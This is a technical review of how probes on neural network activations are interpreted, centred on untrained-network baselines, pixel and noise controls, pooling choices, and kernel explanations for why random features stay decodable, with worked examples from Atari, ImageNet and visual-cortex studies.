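# Untrained-network baselines, control tasks and description length for probes of vision and motion models

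## What a probe measures and where its accuracy can come from

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to find out whether some fact about the network's input can be read from them. The fact might be the part of speech of a word, the digit in a scanned image or the speed of a ball in a video. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) reviews several recent studies that use probes to argue that video models hold physical quantities such as speed and gravity in their inner layers. But a probe often also does well on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so a high score needs an explanation before it can count as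 evidence of learning.

### Layers, activations and weights

Suppose a researcher has short simulated videos of a ball rolling across a plain floor and wants to know whether the ball's horizontal position can be read from the output of an encoder, a network that turns a video into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) generated similar clips with a simulator in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, which gave them the ball's true motion for fitting and checking their probes.

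A computer stores a video as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The encoder passes this list through a series of layers, each made up of many units. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A very common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input.

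Activations differ from video to video, but the weights, which training changes, are the same for all videos. Before training, the software draws every weight at random, which is called random initialisation. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), for instance, drew the starting weights of its language networks uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. Training then shifts the weights in many small steps towards values that do better at some task. For VideoMAE v2, one of the video encoders that Joseph and colleagues studied, the task is to fill in the pixels of hidden parts of a video.

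Freezing a network means keeping its weights fixed. The activations it produces for a video are then a frozen representation of that video, and a researcher can fit a probe to them without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A researcher can also probe an untrained network by freezing its random starting weights and running the same videos through it.

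### Fitting and scoring a probe

For the ball, the simplest probe is a weighted sum. If the encoder gives the activations h₁ to h_d for a clip, the probe's estimate of the horizontal position x is

x̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The researcher might have 1,000 clips with known positions. A standard procedure finds the values of w and b that minimize the squared errors on 800 of them. Most researchers add a penalty on large values of w (ridge regression), which makes the fit more stable when there are many activations and few clips. The strength of that penalty matters. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a fixed penalty weighs more heavily on the activations of an untrained network, because those vary less. When the variable is a category, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums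 into probabilities. More flexible probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

The remaining 200 clips are the held-out data, which are not used to fit the probe. Only the score on these clips counts, because a probe with enough parameters can reproduce any training labels. Linear decodability is how well a weighted sum predicts the variable on held-out data.

For a quantity such as position, the usual score is R²:

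R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean position).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always answers with the mean position has an R² of 0. If the ball's positions have a standard deviation of 50 pixels and the probe is typically off by 10, R² is 1 − 100/2,500, or 0.96. If the ball stays near the middle of the frame and the standard deviation is 12 pixels, the same error gives an R² of only 0.31. R² therefore depends on the videos as well as the probe, which makes values from different datasets hard to compare. R² also has no lower bound. When Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to pictures in one drawing style and applied it without rescaling to pictures in another, R² fell as low as −58.8, although the estimates still rose and fell with the true positions.

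Accuracy, the share of correct answers, suits categories, but it makes a probe look better than it is when one category is rare. If the ball hits a wall in 50 of 1,000 clips, a probe that always predicts "no hit" is 95 percent accurate. A probe that flags 60 clips, 40 of them correctly, is 97 percent accurate, which looks like a small improvement. The F1 score shows the difference between the two probes more clearly. It combines precision, the share of flagged clips that are real hits (here 0.67), with recall, the share of real hits that the probe flags (0.80), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 score is 0.73 for the second probe and zero for the first.

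None of these numbers can be interpreted without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates this with an invented score of 87.8, which could be high or low. Its lower comparison points are trivial guesses, simpler features and randomised versions of the network. Its upper ones include a model trained directly on the probing task, without being restricted to frozen activations.

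### Pixels, patches, tokens and pooling

The exact input to a probe matters almost as much as the network that produced it. Many current vision models are transformers, which first cut the image into square patches. DINOv3-B/16, an image encoder that Kutluozen and colleagues probed, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so it divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a token, here a list of 768 numbers, and its layers then mix information between tokens. Video encoders use patches that also extend over time, so one token covers a small square over a few frames. Models of human movement may not use pixels or patches. In the two that Ghorbani studied, each token represents one frame of a moving skeleton.

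A researcher can hand the probe all the tokens side by side, which gives 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers per picture. These are unpooled features. Or the researcher can average the tokens,

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N,

and give the probe the 768 numbers of the average. *Zero-Flow Encoders* follows this recipe, with a rescaling step after the average, and *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) takes it from the standard evaluation of masked autoencoders. Some transformers also have an extra summary token, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch and can serve in place of the average.

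One reason to pool is to save memory. Alain and Bengio reported that the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations, so a single probe would take up gigabytes. Another reason is to limit overfitting, because a weighted sum with 150,528 adjustable weights can usually match any labels for 800 training clips.

But pooling can discard the information a probe is meant to detect. In unpooled features, the order of the tokens encodes position, so a ball on the left changes the values for the left-hand patches. If each token described only the contents of its own patch, moving the ball from one patch to another would only reorder the tokens and leave their average unchanged. Position survives averaging only if the tokens also carry some information about their location. Those in trained DINOv3 evidently do, since Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the positions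 of people and animals in drawn scenes from the averaged patches with a mean R² of 0.82, against 0.88 from the CLS token. The average was better for the small animals (0.91 against 0.87) and worse for the larger people (0.77 against 0.89). Joseph and colleagues relied mainly on averaged patches but added probes that keep the patches separate, because averaging can hide structure in space or time. A low score on pooled features may therefore be due to the pooling rather than the network.

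### Four sources of a high score

A high R² for the ball's position means that the encoder's layers hold information about the ball, but all of that information was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio recalled the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no step of processing can add information about a variable that was not in the input of that step. The layers can, however, change how easy the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph is useful to a person who needs to escape. A probe measures how easily one kind of predictor can extract the information, and four things can make the extraction easy.

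A probe's accuracy can come from the input itself, since a variable such as position may be easy to read from the pixels. If a ball is the only bright thing in a dark frame, its horizontal position is the sum of each pixel's brightness times its column number, divided by the total brightness. As long as the total stays constant, this is a weighted sum of pixels, which a linear probe can compute. Real scenes are harder, and how much harder depends on the variable. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports probe errors in millimetres for a simulated robot scene. Always guessing the average position of the robot's hand gave an error of 210.5 mm, and a linear probe on raw pixels reduced this to 33.6 mm. For the object in the scene, the pixels helped much less, reducing the error from 189.0 to 84.1 mm. Probes on four trained video encoders had errors between 9.8 and 21.1 mm on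 both targets. Most of their apparent success with the hand was therefore available from the pixels, but a large part of their success with the object was not.

**The architecture.** A network's structure can preserve a variable, or make it easier for a probe to read, whatever the weights are. For example, if a layer processes each region of a frame separately and keeps the results in order, an object's position affects which of the layer's outputs change. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) passed screens of the video game Pong through six encoders with random, untrained weights, each of which turned a screen into 3,136 unpooled numbers. Weighted sums of these numbers predicted the positions of the ball and both paddles on held-out screens with an R² between 0.832 and 0.985. This result doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture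 rather than the input, since a weighted sum of the raw pixels might locate a small ball on an unchanging background about as well.

**Training.** In this case, training has made the variable readable from the network's features, which is what most studies are meant to show. In a cluttered street scene, no fixed weighting of pixels will follow one ball among other moving things, so a network may need to learn features that pick it out. Researchers sometimes infer learning from how scores change with depth. Joseph and colleagues found that the direction of motion became readable only about a third of the way through their trained encoders, whereas speed was readable from the earliest layers. The late rise for direction suggests that the intervening layers compute something, but it doesn't by itself show that the learned weights are responsible, because an untrained network has the same layers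 in the same order.

A probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself, because a flexible probe trained on enough labels can learn to compute the variable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. For example, a large neural network trained on the pixels of the rolling-ball clips will learn to find the balls. Testing on held-out data does not rule this out, since a rule for finding balls works on new clips too. It does detect a probe that has only memorised its training examples, provided the test set does not contain those examples or close copies of them.

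Fitting the same probe to the raw input measures how much the input contributes to the probe's accuracy, and fitting it to an untrained copy of the network measures how much the architecture contributes. The gap between trained and untrained scores measures the contribution of training, while control tasks and description length measure that of the probe itself. In practice, these contributions overlap. For example, an untrained copy receives the same videos and is tested with the same probe, so its score already includes the contribution of the pixels.

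Even when a probe's score clearly comes from training, later layers may never use the variable it finds, as Barez and colleagues stress. The variable may also be a minor part of what the layer represents. Kutluozen and colleagues predicted object positions from the CLS features of trained DINOv3 with an R² of 0.88, but when they reversed the regression, the positions explained 18 percent of the variance in the features.

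### From handwritten digits to language and back

Alain and Bengio ran into this problem at the outset. They trained a small network to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST and placed linear probes before and after each operation. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. After training, the probes' error fell at nearly every step through the network. This regularity surprised them because the training objective does not require it. But the error had also fallen with depth before training, when all the weights were random. Test error went from 8 percent to 2 percent, and the first ReLU made the largest difference. Alain and Bengio remarked that random projections can be useful for classification, as earlier work had shown, and moved on to larger trained networks.

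Language researchers developed formal controls for this problem. Zhang and Bowman found that, with plenty of labelled data, a probe of an untrained network was only 3 percentage points less accurate at labelling parts of speech than a probe of the best trained network. A year later, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label and measure how well a probe can memorise these labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, then replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, which reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

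Two of these tools depend on features of text that video lacks. A control task needs items that recur. The word "dog" appears in many sentences, so a probe can memorise a random label for "dog" in training and repeat it in the test. Video frames have no such vocabulary, so researchers have to decide which frames count as the same item before assigning random labels. Belinkov noted that it was unclear how to extend control tasks even to properties of whole sentences.

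Voita and Titov's definition of description length assumes a fixed number K of possible labels, so sending one label without a model takes log₂K bits. Parts of speech fit this definition well, with 45 tags in their data. A ball's position is continuous, so K is undefined until someone chooses how finely to measure it.

Neighbouring frames can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Suppose the ball moves 2 pixels per frame and a researcher randomly divides the frames into training and test sets. Most test frames then have an almost identical neighbour in the training set. A flexible enough probe can match a test frame to its neighbour and output the neighbour's label. Its error is then only 2 pixels, which gives an R² above 0.99 in the earlier example, even if it has learned no general rule for locating a ball. Splitting the data by source prevents this. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy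 in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes probes for motion variables in a frozen video model, with all clips from one video kept on the same side of every split. Ghorbani tested on text prompts that were not used in training, and also checked whether results held among motions generated from the same prompt. A probe that has only learned that "a person jumps forward" produces more time in the air than "a person walks" can score well across prompts without predicting how time in the air varies from one jump to another.

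## Untrained networks as a baseline for image probes

To build an untrained baseline, a researcher takes the code that defines a network, has it draw new random weights, freezes them and repeats the whole probing experiment. Let θ* stand for the trained weights, and let S(θ) be the held-out score of a probe on the network with weights θ. If θ₁ to θ_K are K independent draws from the distribution that supplies the starting weights for training, the baseline is

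S₀ = [S(θ₁) + … + S(θ_K)] / K,

and the trained-untrained gap is

G = S(θ*) − S₀.

The researcher uses the same images, training and test split, layer, pooling and kind of probe for the trained and untrained networks. Each draw of random weights needs a newly fitted probe, because unit 17 in one random network does not correspond to unit 17 in the next. Anyone who trains a network can save its starting weights and use them as one of the draws. This is rarely possible with a downloaded model, so the researcher has to use only new draws from the same initialization distribution.

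### Initialisation, normalisation and tuning

The distribution of the starting weights determines how large the activations are. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme for networks with ReLU units. This scheme draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps the activations about the same size from layer to layer. For a filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels, n is 576 and the standard deviation is 0.059.

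If a researcher instead uses a standard deviation of 0.01, each such layer shrinks the activations about sixfold, and five layers shrink them about 7,000-fold. If the units are ReLUs without biases, only the scale of the activations changes, so a linear probe without a penalty scores exactly as before. A ridge probe with a fixed penalty does much worse, because it would need weights about 7,000 times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty discourages large weights. This is an extreme case of the problem Kutluozen and colleagues raised about fixed penalties. Rescaling every feature to the same variance and choosing a new penalty for each network on validation data removes most of the problem.

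Batch normalisation can also make the comparison between trained and untrained networks unfair. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages, which it uses after training. A new network has no running averages, so the software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, and the layer passes its input through unchanged. As a result, only the trained network has normalised activations.

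*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) tested whether this mattered for a comparison with human brain scans. An untrained convolutional network had matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a network trained by backpropagation, the standard method. The researchers left the random filters unchanged and computed the missing statistics by running images through the network, using either CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, or THINGS, a collection of object photographs. The untrained network stayed ahead by 0.041 and 0.033 in correlation, with all five random seeds in each case. Other baselines may be less robust, and checking them takes only one pass over some images.

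### Pixels, noise and guesses

A majority guess ignores the image and always gives the most common label in the training data. It measures how much of a score comes from unbalanced labels.

A researcher can test the evaluation itself by giving the probe Gaussian noise instead of the network's features. Each image gets as many random numbers as the network has features, drawn independently of the image. On held-out images, this probe should do no better than guessing. If it does better, information about the test labels has probably reached the probe. This test cannot reveal near-duplicate frames, because two almost identical frames receive unrelated random numbers.

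A probe on raw pixels measures what a weighted sum could read from the image without a network. An Atari screen of 160 by 210 pixels has 33,600 values even in greyscale, and a probe with that many inputs may overfit and score badly for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by probing the principal components of the pixels instead, keeping as many components as the network has features. These are the weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation across the dataset. But small objects contribute very little of that variation, so the first 256 components may leave out a four-pixel ball even though it is plainly visible on the screen.

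Unlike either pixel baseline, an untrained network applies nonlinear operations in a fixed spatial arrangement. If a probe performs better on the network's activations than on pixels, the architecture has made the variable easier to decode.

### Game screens

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, included a random network in a comparison on 22 Atari 2600 games. The games store the positions of objects, the score and the clock in particular bytes of the console's 128-byte working memory. The team used annotated source code to identify these bytes, which gave them exact labels for every frame.

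A player that pressed buttons at random generated the frames for the main results. The team fitted each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000, with no duplicates between the training and test sets. All the encoders shared one convolutional architecture and produced 256 numbers per frame. Each probe was a linear classifier with 256 classes, one for each possible value of a byte.

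The comparison included four encoders trained without labels, of which the team's own ST-DIM did best overall. ST-DIM learns to tell consecutive frames from unrelated ones by comparing patches of the screen. The team also trained an encoder and its probe together on the labels, as an upper bound. The F1 scores for some games, and the averages by type of variable, were as follows.

| | Majority guess | Random network | ST-DIM | Supervised |
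|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Boxing | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Pong | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| River Raid | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| **Mean of 22 games** | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
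| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On average, the random network scored 44 percent of the way from guessing to full supervision, but results varied widely by game. ST-DIM's training added only 0.02 to the random network's score in River Raid, but 0.64 in Pong.

Averaged by type, the random network barely beat a guess for small objects such as balls and missiles, but reached 0.58 for scores and clocks. A plausible reason is that a score display always sits in the same place and shows the same few digit shapes, whereas a ball is a handful of pixels that can be anywhere. Training with ST-DIM added similar amounts to the random baseline for both types: 0.32 for small objects, to reach 0.51, and 0.29 for displays, to reach 0.87. ST-DIM's probe scores alone would suggest that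 it had learned displays far better than small objects.

One of the trained encoders, a variational autoencoder that learns to compress and reconstruct each frame, averaged 0.40, below the random network's 0.44. It was ahead in 11 games, behind in 9 and level in 2, but it was far behind in some, including Freeway (0.01 against 0.50) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.38 against 0.68). Anand and colleagues suggested that the random network did well because of the built-in structure of convolutional networks. They did not probe raw pixels, so their results cannot separate the effect of that structure from the effect of Atari's simple graphics.

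An untrained score from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another, because the number of features and the metric can differ. In Pong, the random network of Anand and colleagues had an F1 of 0.17, while in Norton's other 2026 paper weighted sums of random features recovered the positions of the ball and paddles with an R² of at least 0.83. The encoders are similar, but Norton's probes used 3,136 features and those of Anand and colleagues used 256. The two metrics also treat small errors differently. A probe that misses by one pixel on every frame can have an R² near 1, but its F1 as a classifier of exact byte values is 0.

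### Photographs

The choice of layer matters more with photographs than with game screens. In *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tabulated linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for each of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right about 0.1 percent of the time. The middle three rows of the table are for BiGAN, which learns without labels by generating images and reversing the process. To train it on only one or ten photographs, the team made more than a million cropped, rotated and recoloured copies.

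| Accuracy (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| BiGAN, ten photographs | 16.2 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| BiGAN, 1.28 million photographs | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| Trained with labels, 1.28 million photographs | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

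Probe accuracy on the random network peaks at the second layer and then declines, while accuracy on the supervised network rises through the fifth. The gap between them grows from 7.7 points at the first layer to 36.4 at the fifth. Comparing each network's best layer gives a gap of 33.4 points. A comparison of final layers alone therefore combines what training added with what the random network lost after its second layer. In Alain and Bengio's small random network, by contrast, depth helped with handwritten digits, so the best layer of an untrained network has to be found for each task.

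The gap at the early layers is also a poor measure of how much a network has learned from its training images. Training on a single photograph and its altered copies was enough to match full supervision at the first layer, but BiGAN trained on ten photographs fell below random weights from the second layer on. On CIFAR-10, Asano and colleagues also trained on one image without making altered copies. Accuracy at the four layers they probed was 57.9, 56.2, 54.2 and 47.8 percent, against 57.8, 55.5, 54.2 and 47.3 percent for random weights. Without the random-weights baseline, these results would not have shown that the training had achieved almost nothing.

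Asano and colleagues took the results for the random and supervised ImageNet networks from Zhang et al. (2017), but trained the one-photograph and ten-photograph networks themselves, using a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation. Differences of a point or two between the two sets of results may therefore come from the set-up.

In *Probing the State of the Art*, Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019) fitted linear classifiers to four downloaded pretrained encoders and to copies of them with random weights. ResNet-50 and AMDIM were trained on ImageNet, the first with labels and the second without. CorrFlow and TimeCycle were trained on unlabelled video by tracking colours or patches from frame to frame.

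| Encoder | Number of features | CIFAR-10, trained | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, trained | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90.5% | 37.6% | 72.9% | 14.2% |
| AMDIM | 192,000 | 87.7% | 55.4% | 66.7% | 32.6% |
| CorrFlow | 4,096 | 59.7% | 52.0% | 31.4% | 25.2% |
| TimeCycle | 8,192 | 67.2% | 81.3% | 38.9% | 61.8% |

Untrained ResNet-50 has the lowest scores and the fewest features, each averaged over all positions in the image. Untrained AMDIM did better with almost a hundred times as many features. The number of features cannot fully explain the scores, since CorrFlow came within 4 points of AMDIM on CIFAR-10 with a small fraction of its features. Resnick and colleagues concluded that the architectures popular in self-supervised learning may favour good features even before training. They also conceded that insufficient tuning could explain the differences,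 although they had searched over probe settings for every model.

Unusually, TimeCycle's untrained network beat the trained one, by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. The result held across several seeds. Resnick and colleagues inferred that TimeCycle's training objective produces image representations that a linear probe cannot easily separate. Image size may also have contributed. In their video experiments they gave TimeCycle crops of 128 or 256 pixels, whereas CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and this change may hurt trained filters more than random ones.

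The random score is also surprisingly high. It is 26 points above the next best random encoder in the table, and the random AlexNet of Asano and colleagues reached at most 57.8 percent on the same pictures. Resnick and colleagues found the random TimeCycle features relatively similar to those of the trained ResNet-50. A loading script that left some pretrained weights in place would produce the same pattern. This is only a possibility, but it is worth confirming that every layer received new weights.

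### Frozen random encoders for game-playing agents

Training an agent to play a game through a frozen random encoder is a more demanding test, because the agent must choose its actions using only the encoder's output. Norton trained such agents on four Atari games. The encoder has three convolutional layers and turns four successive greyscale screens into 3,136 numbers. Two layers of 64 units each then feed the outputs that choose the action and estimate future reward. Training updates only the layers after the encoder in the frozen condition, and the whole network in the control condition.

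Pong rewards run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21. Three agents with frozen random encoders averaged +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7, and three with trainable encoders averaged +14.4, +20.5 and +20.6. The frozen agents' mean is 1.4 points lower, but agents within the same condition differ by up to 6.2 points. With one seed per condition, the random encoder could have scored anywhere from 4.3 points higher to 6.5 points lower than the trainable one.

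In the three frozen agents, only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the first learned layer were active, compared with all 64 in the trainable agents. When Norton switched the active units off, reward fell to −21 in every case. A few nonlinear functions of the random features were therefore enough to play Pong well, which is consistent with how few variables describe the game. The agent with 5 active units had the lowest reward of the three. Norton suggests that the random encoder may limit how much usable information the agent can extract, but acknowledges that three agents are too few to establish this.

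These rewards don't measure linear decodability, because the layers after the encoder act as a flexible nonlinear probe trained on hundreds of millions of frames, compared with 35,000 in the Atari study. High reward may also require little vision. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, pressing "up" all the time earns about 65 percent of the best possible reward. This blind strategy is a baseline for reward, just as guessing the most common class is a baseline for accuracy.

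An agent can also score without reading the screen by memorising a sequence of button presses. Researchers guard against this with "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. Norton's frozen Breakout agents, trained without sticky actions, lost between 41 and 93 percent of their reward when these were added. Agents trained with sticky actions at full strength from the start did not learn Breakout at all. The random encoder may still have made the ball's position available, but the rewards alone are weak evidence of it.

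### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use untrained networks to find out why image classifiers resemble the primate visual system. They measure this resemblance in two ways. The first is effectively a probe, in which the researcher fits a regression from a network's features to the activity recorded in a brain area and tests it on new images. The second, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. The researcher measures how much the network's activations differ between each pair of images, does the same for the brain's responses, and correlates the two lists.

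In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues applied the second method to nine architectures and 62 pictures of objects. They studied the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that responds to whole objects. All nine networks predicted IT responses well, but only after task training and a further step that reweighted their features to fit the brain data. The reweighting brings the method closer to a probe and can hide differences between networks that a direct comparison would reveal.

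Random weights seem to do better at earlier stages. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports this pattern for random networks that are complex enough. It matches the AlexNet results, in which random weights lost least at the first layer. Early visual areas respond largely to edges and local contrast, and random filters followed by a ReLU pick up some of that.

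In the 2026 comparison of learning rules, the untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one, though it classified pictures with 10 percent accuracy and the trained one with 75 percent. The researchers could not distinguish networks across that range of accuracy by how well they matched IT. But the untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither network reproduced much of the measured pattern, although noise in brain scans limits how high any model's correlation can be. The comparison also used images at 224 by 224 pixels. If the trained network had learned from pictures of CIFAR-10's size, its filters were applied at a different scale from the one they were trained on, as TimeCycle's may have been.

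Optimising the architecture can also improve a network whose weights are random. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* evolved convolutional architectures over many rounds, keeping those that best matched brain data. With random weights, the selected networks matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did, in both regression and similarity analysis. The brain data had shaped the structure of these networks even though their weights were untrained. The baseline in a probing study must therefore use the same architecture as the trained network, with no tuning to raise the random score.

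Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reached a much less favourable result for untrained networks with a different measure. They recorded the activations of 162 vision models, nearly all of them trained, just before the output layer for 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs and broke the resulting matrix down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension w assigns every photograph a non-negative number, which might be high for animals or for red things. The universality of dimension k in model m is its average agreement with the matching dimension in each of the other M − 1 models:

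U(m, k) = Σ cos²(w in model m, matching w in the other model) / (M − 1).

After a correction that sets chance agreement to about 0, the highest score for any dimension was 0.54. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near 0. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

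Untrained networks may still contain features a probe could use, because features that vary little from image to image hardly affect the similarity matrix, but a probe can give them large weights. Trained networks can also have low universality scores. Mahner and colleagues included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Average scores for groups of similar tasks ranged from 0.05 for denoising to 0.12 for object classification, well below the median of 0.22 for the whole collection.

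### Convolutional networks and transformers

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) compared architectures directly in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to Adrien's news summary of the study, *AI*, they built dozens of variants of transformers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and compared the responses of these wide, random networks with brain recordings from monkeys and humans. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that convolutional networks that changed dimensionality in specific ways came close to classic pretrained models.

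In a convolutional network, pooling compresses one dimensionality, the grid of positions, and additional filters expand another, the number of channels at each position. In a commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) took the study as evidence that structure alone can help explain why models resemble brains.

An architecture's advantage with random weights may shrink once every network has learned the same task. Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet, Mahner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of architecture on universality. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies used different measures.

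A convolutional network applies a nonlinear function right after its first filters, whereas a transformer such as DINOv3-B/16 first computes only weighted sums. These turn the 768 values of a patch (16 by 16 pixels in three colours) into the 768 numbers of a token. With random weights, this step can almost always be reversed exactly, so a linear probe on all the unpooled tokens can compute any weighted sum of the pixels and nothing more. At this stage, the untrained baseline is the same as the raw-pixel baseline if the probe is trained without a regularization penalty.

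Averaging the tokens preserves an object's position only if each token carries some information about its own location. In an untrained copy, the first step adds no such information. Later layers mix information between tokens, but small random weights spread attention almost evenly, so every token receives nearly the same addition, which contains little information about that token's location. The tokens of trained DINOv3 do carry location information. With the same networks and images, the trained-untrained gap for an object's position should therefore be much larger with averaged tokens than with unpooled ones.

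## Why random weights leave visual variables easy to read out

Probes of untrained networks range from barely better than guessing, for the small objects in Atari games, to almost as good as probes of trained networks. Much of this variation comes from how a linear probe works on random features. With enough random units, the probe's predictions depend only on how similar a new image is to each training image. The architecture determines this measure of similarity, which is called a kernel.

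### From random ReLU units to a kernel

Take a single layer of m ReLU units with random weights. Write a video frame as a list x of pixel values, and give each unit j its own list of weights w_j, with every entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. The random features of the frame are

φ(x) = (1/√m) · [max(0, w₁·x), …, max(0, w_m·x)],

where w·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The factor 1/√m keeps the overall size of the features steady as m grows.

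A ridge probe computes v·φ(x) for some list of weights v. Suppose v had a part at right angles to the features of all N training frames. That part would change no training prediction and would only add to the penalty, so the fitting procedure removes it. What remains of v is a weighted sum of the training frames' features, which turns the prediction for a new frame into

ŷ(x) = α₁ φ(x₁)·φ(x) + … + α_N φ(x_N)·φ(x).

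The coefficients are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y lists the training labels with their mean subtracted, λ is the strength of the penalty, and K is the matrix of dot products φ(x_i)·φ(x_j) for all pairs of training frames. The features now matter only through dot products between frames.

Each of these products is an average over the m units:

φ(x)·φ(x′) = (1/m) Σ max(0, w_j·x) · max(0, w_j·x′).

Since the units are independent draws, the average settles on its expected value as m grows. For standard normal weights this value has a closed form, which Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, credit to Cho and Saul (2009):

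k(x, x′) = |x||x′|/(2π) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two frames and |x| is the length of x. Ridge regression on random ReLU features therefore approaches kernel ridge regression with k, whichever random weights the software happened to draw. For two frames of length 1, k is 0.5 if they are identical, 0.30 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.16 at a right angle.

The formula also shows which functions of the pixels such a probe learns easily. For frames of length 1, let u = cos θ, which equals x·x′. Expanding in powers of u gives

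k = (1/2π) · (1 + (π/2)u + u²/2 + u⁴/24 + …).

The term in u corresponds to weighted sums of pixels, and the term in u² to weighted sums of products of two pixels. When the frames are identical, the term in u supplies 50 percent of the total, the constant 32 percent, the term in u² 16 percent, and all higher terms together 2 percent. So a variable that is a weighted sum of pixels, such as the position of a single bright ball on a dark floor, stays easy to read out after a random layer. The layer also makes some products of two pixels available, which a linear probe on the raw frame could not use. It helps very little with variables that depend on products of many pixels.

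### What a random layer does to distances

Random weights preserve much of the geometry of the input even with a moderate number of units. A random layer with m units and no ReLU, scaled to preserve squared lengths on average, turns the difference between two frames into m independent normal numbers. The sum of their squares is the new squared distance between the frames, and its relative standard deviation is √(2/m). With 768 units, the squared distance typically changes by about 5 percent, regardless of the number of pixels.

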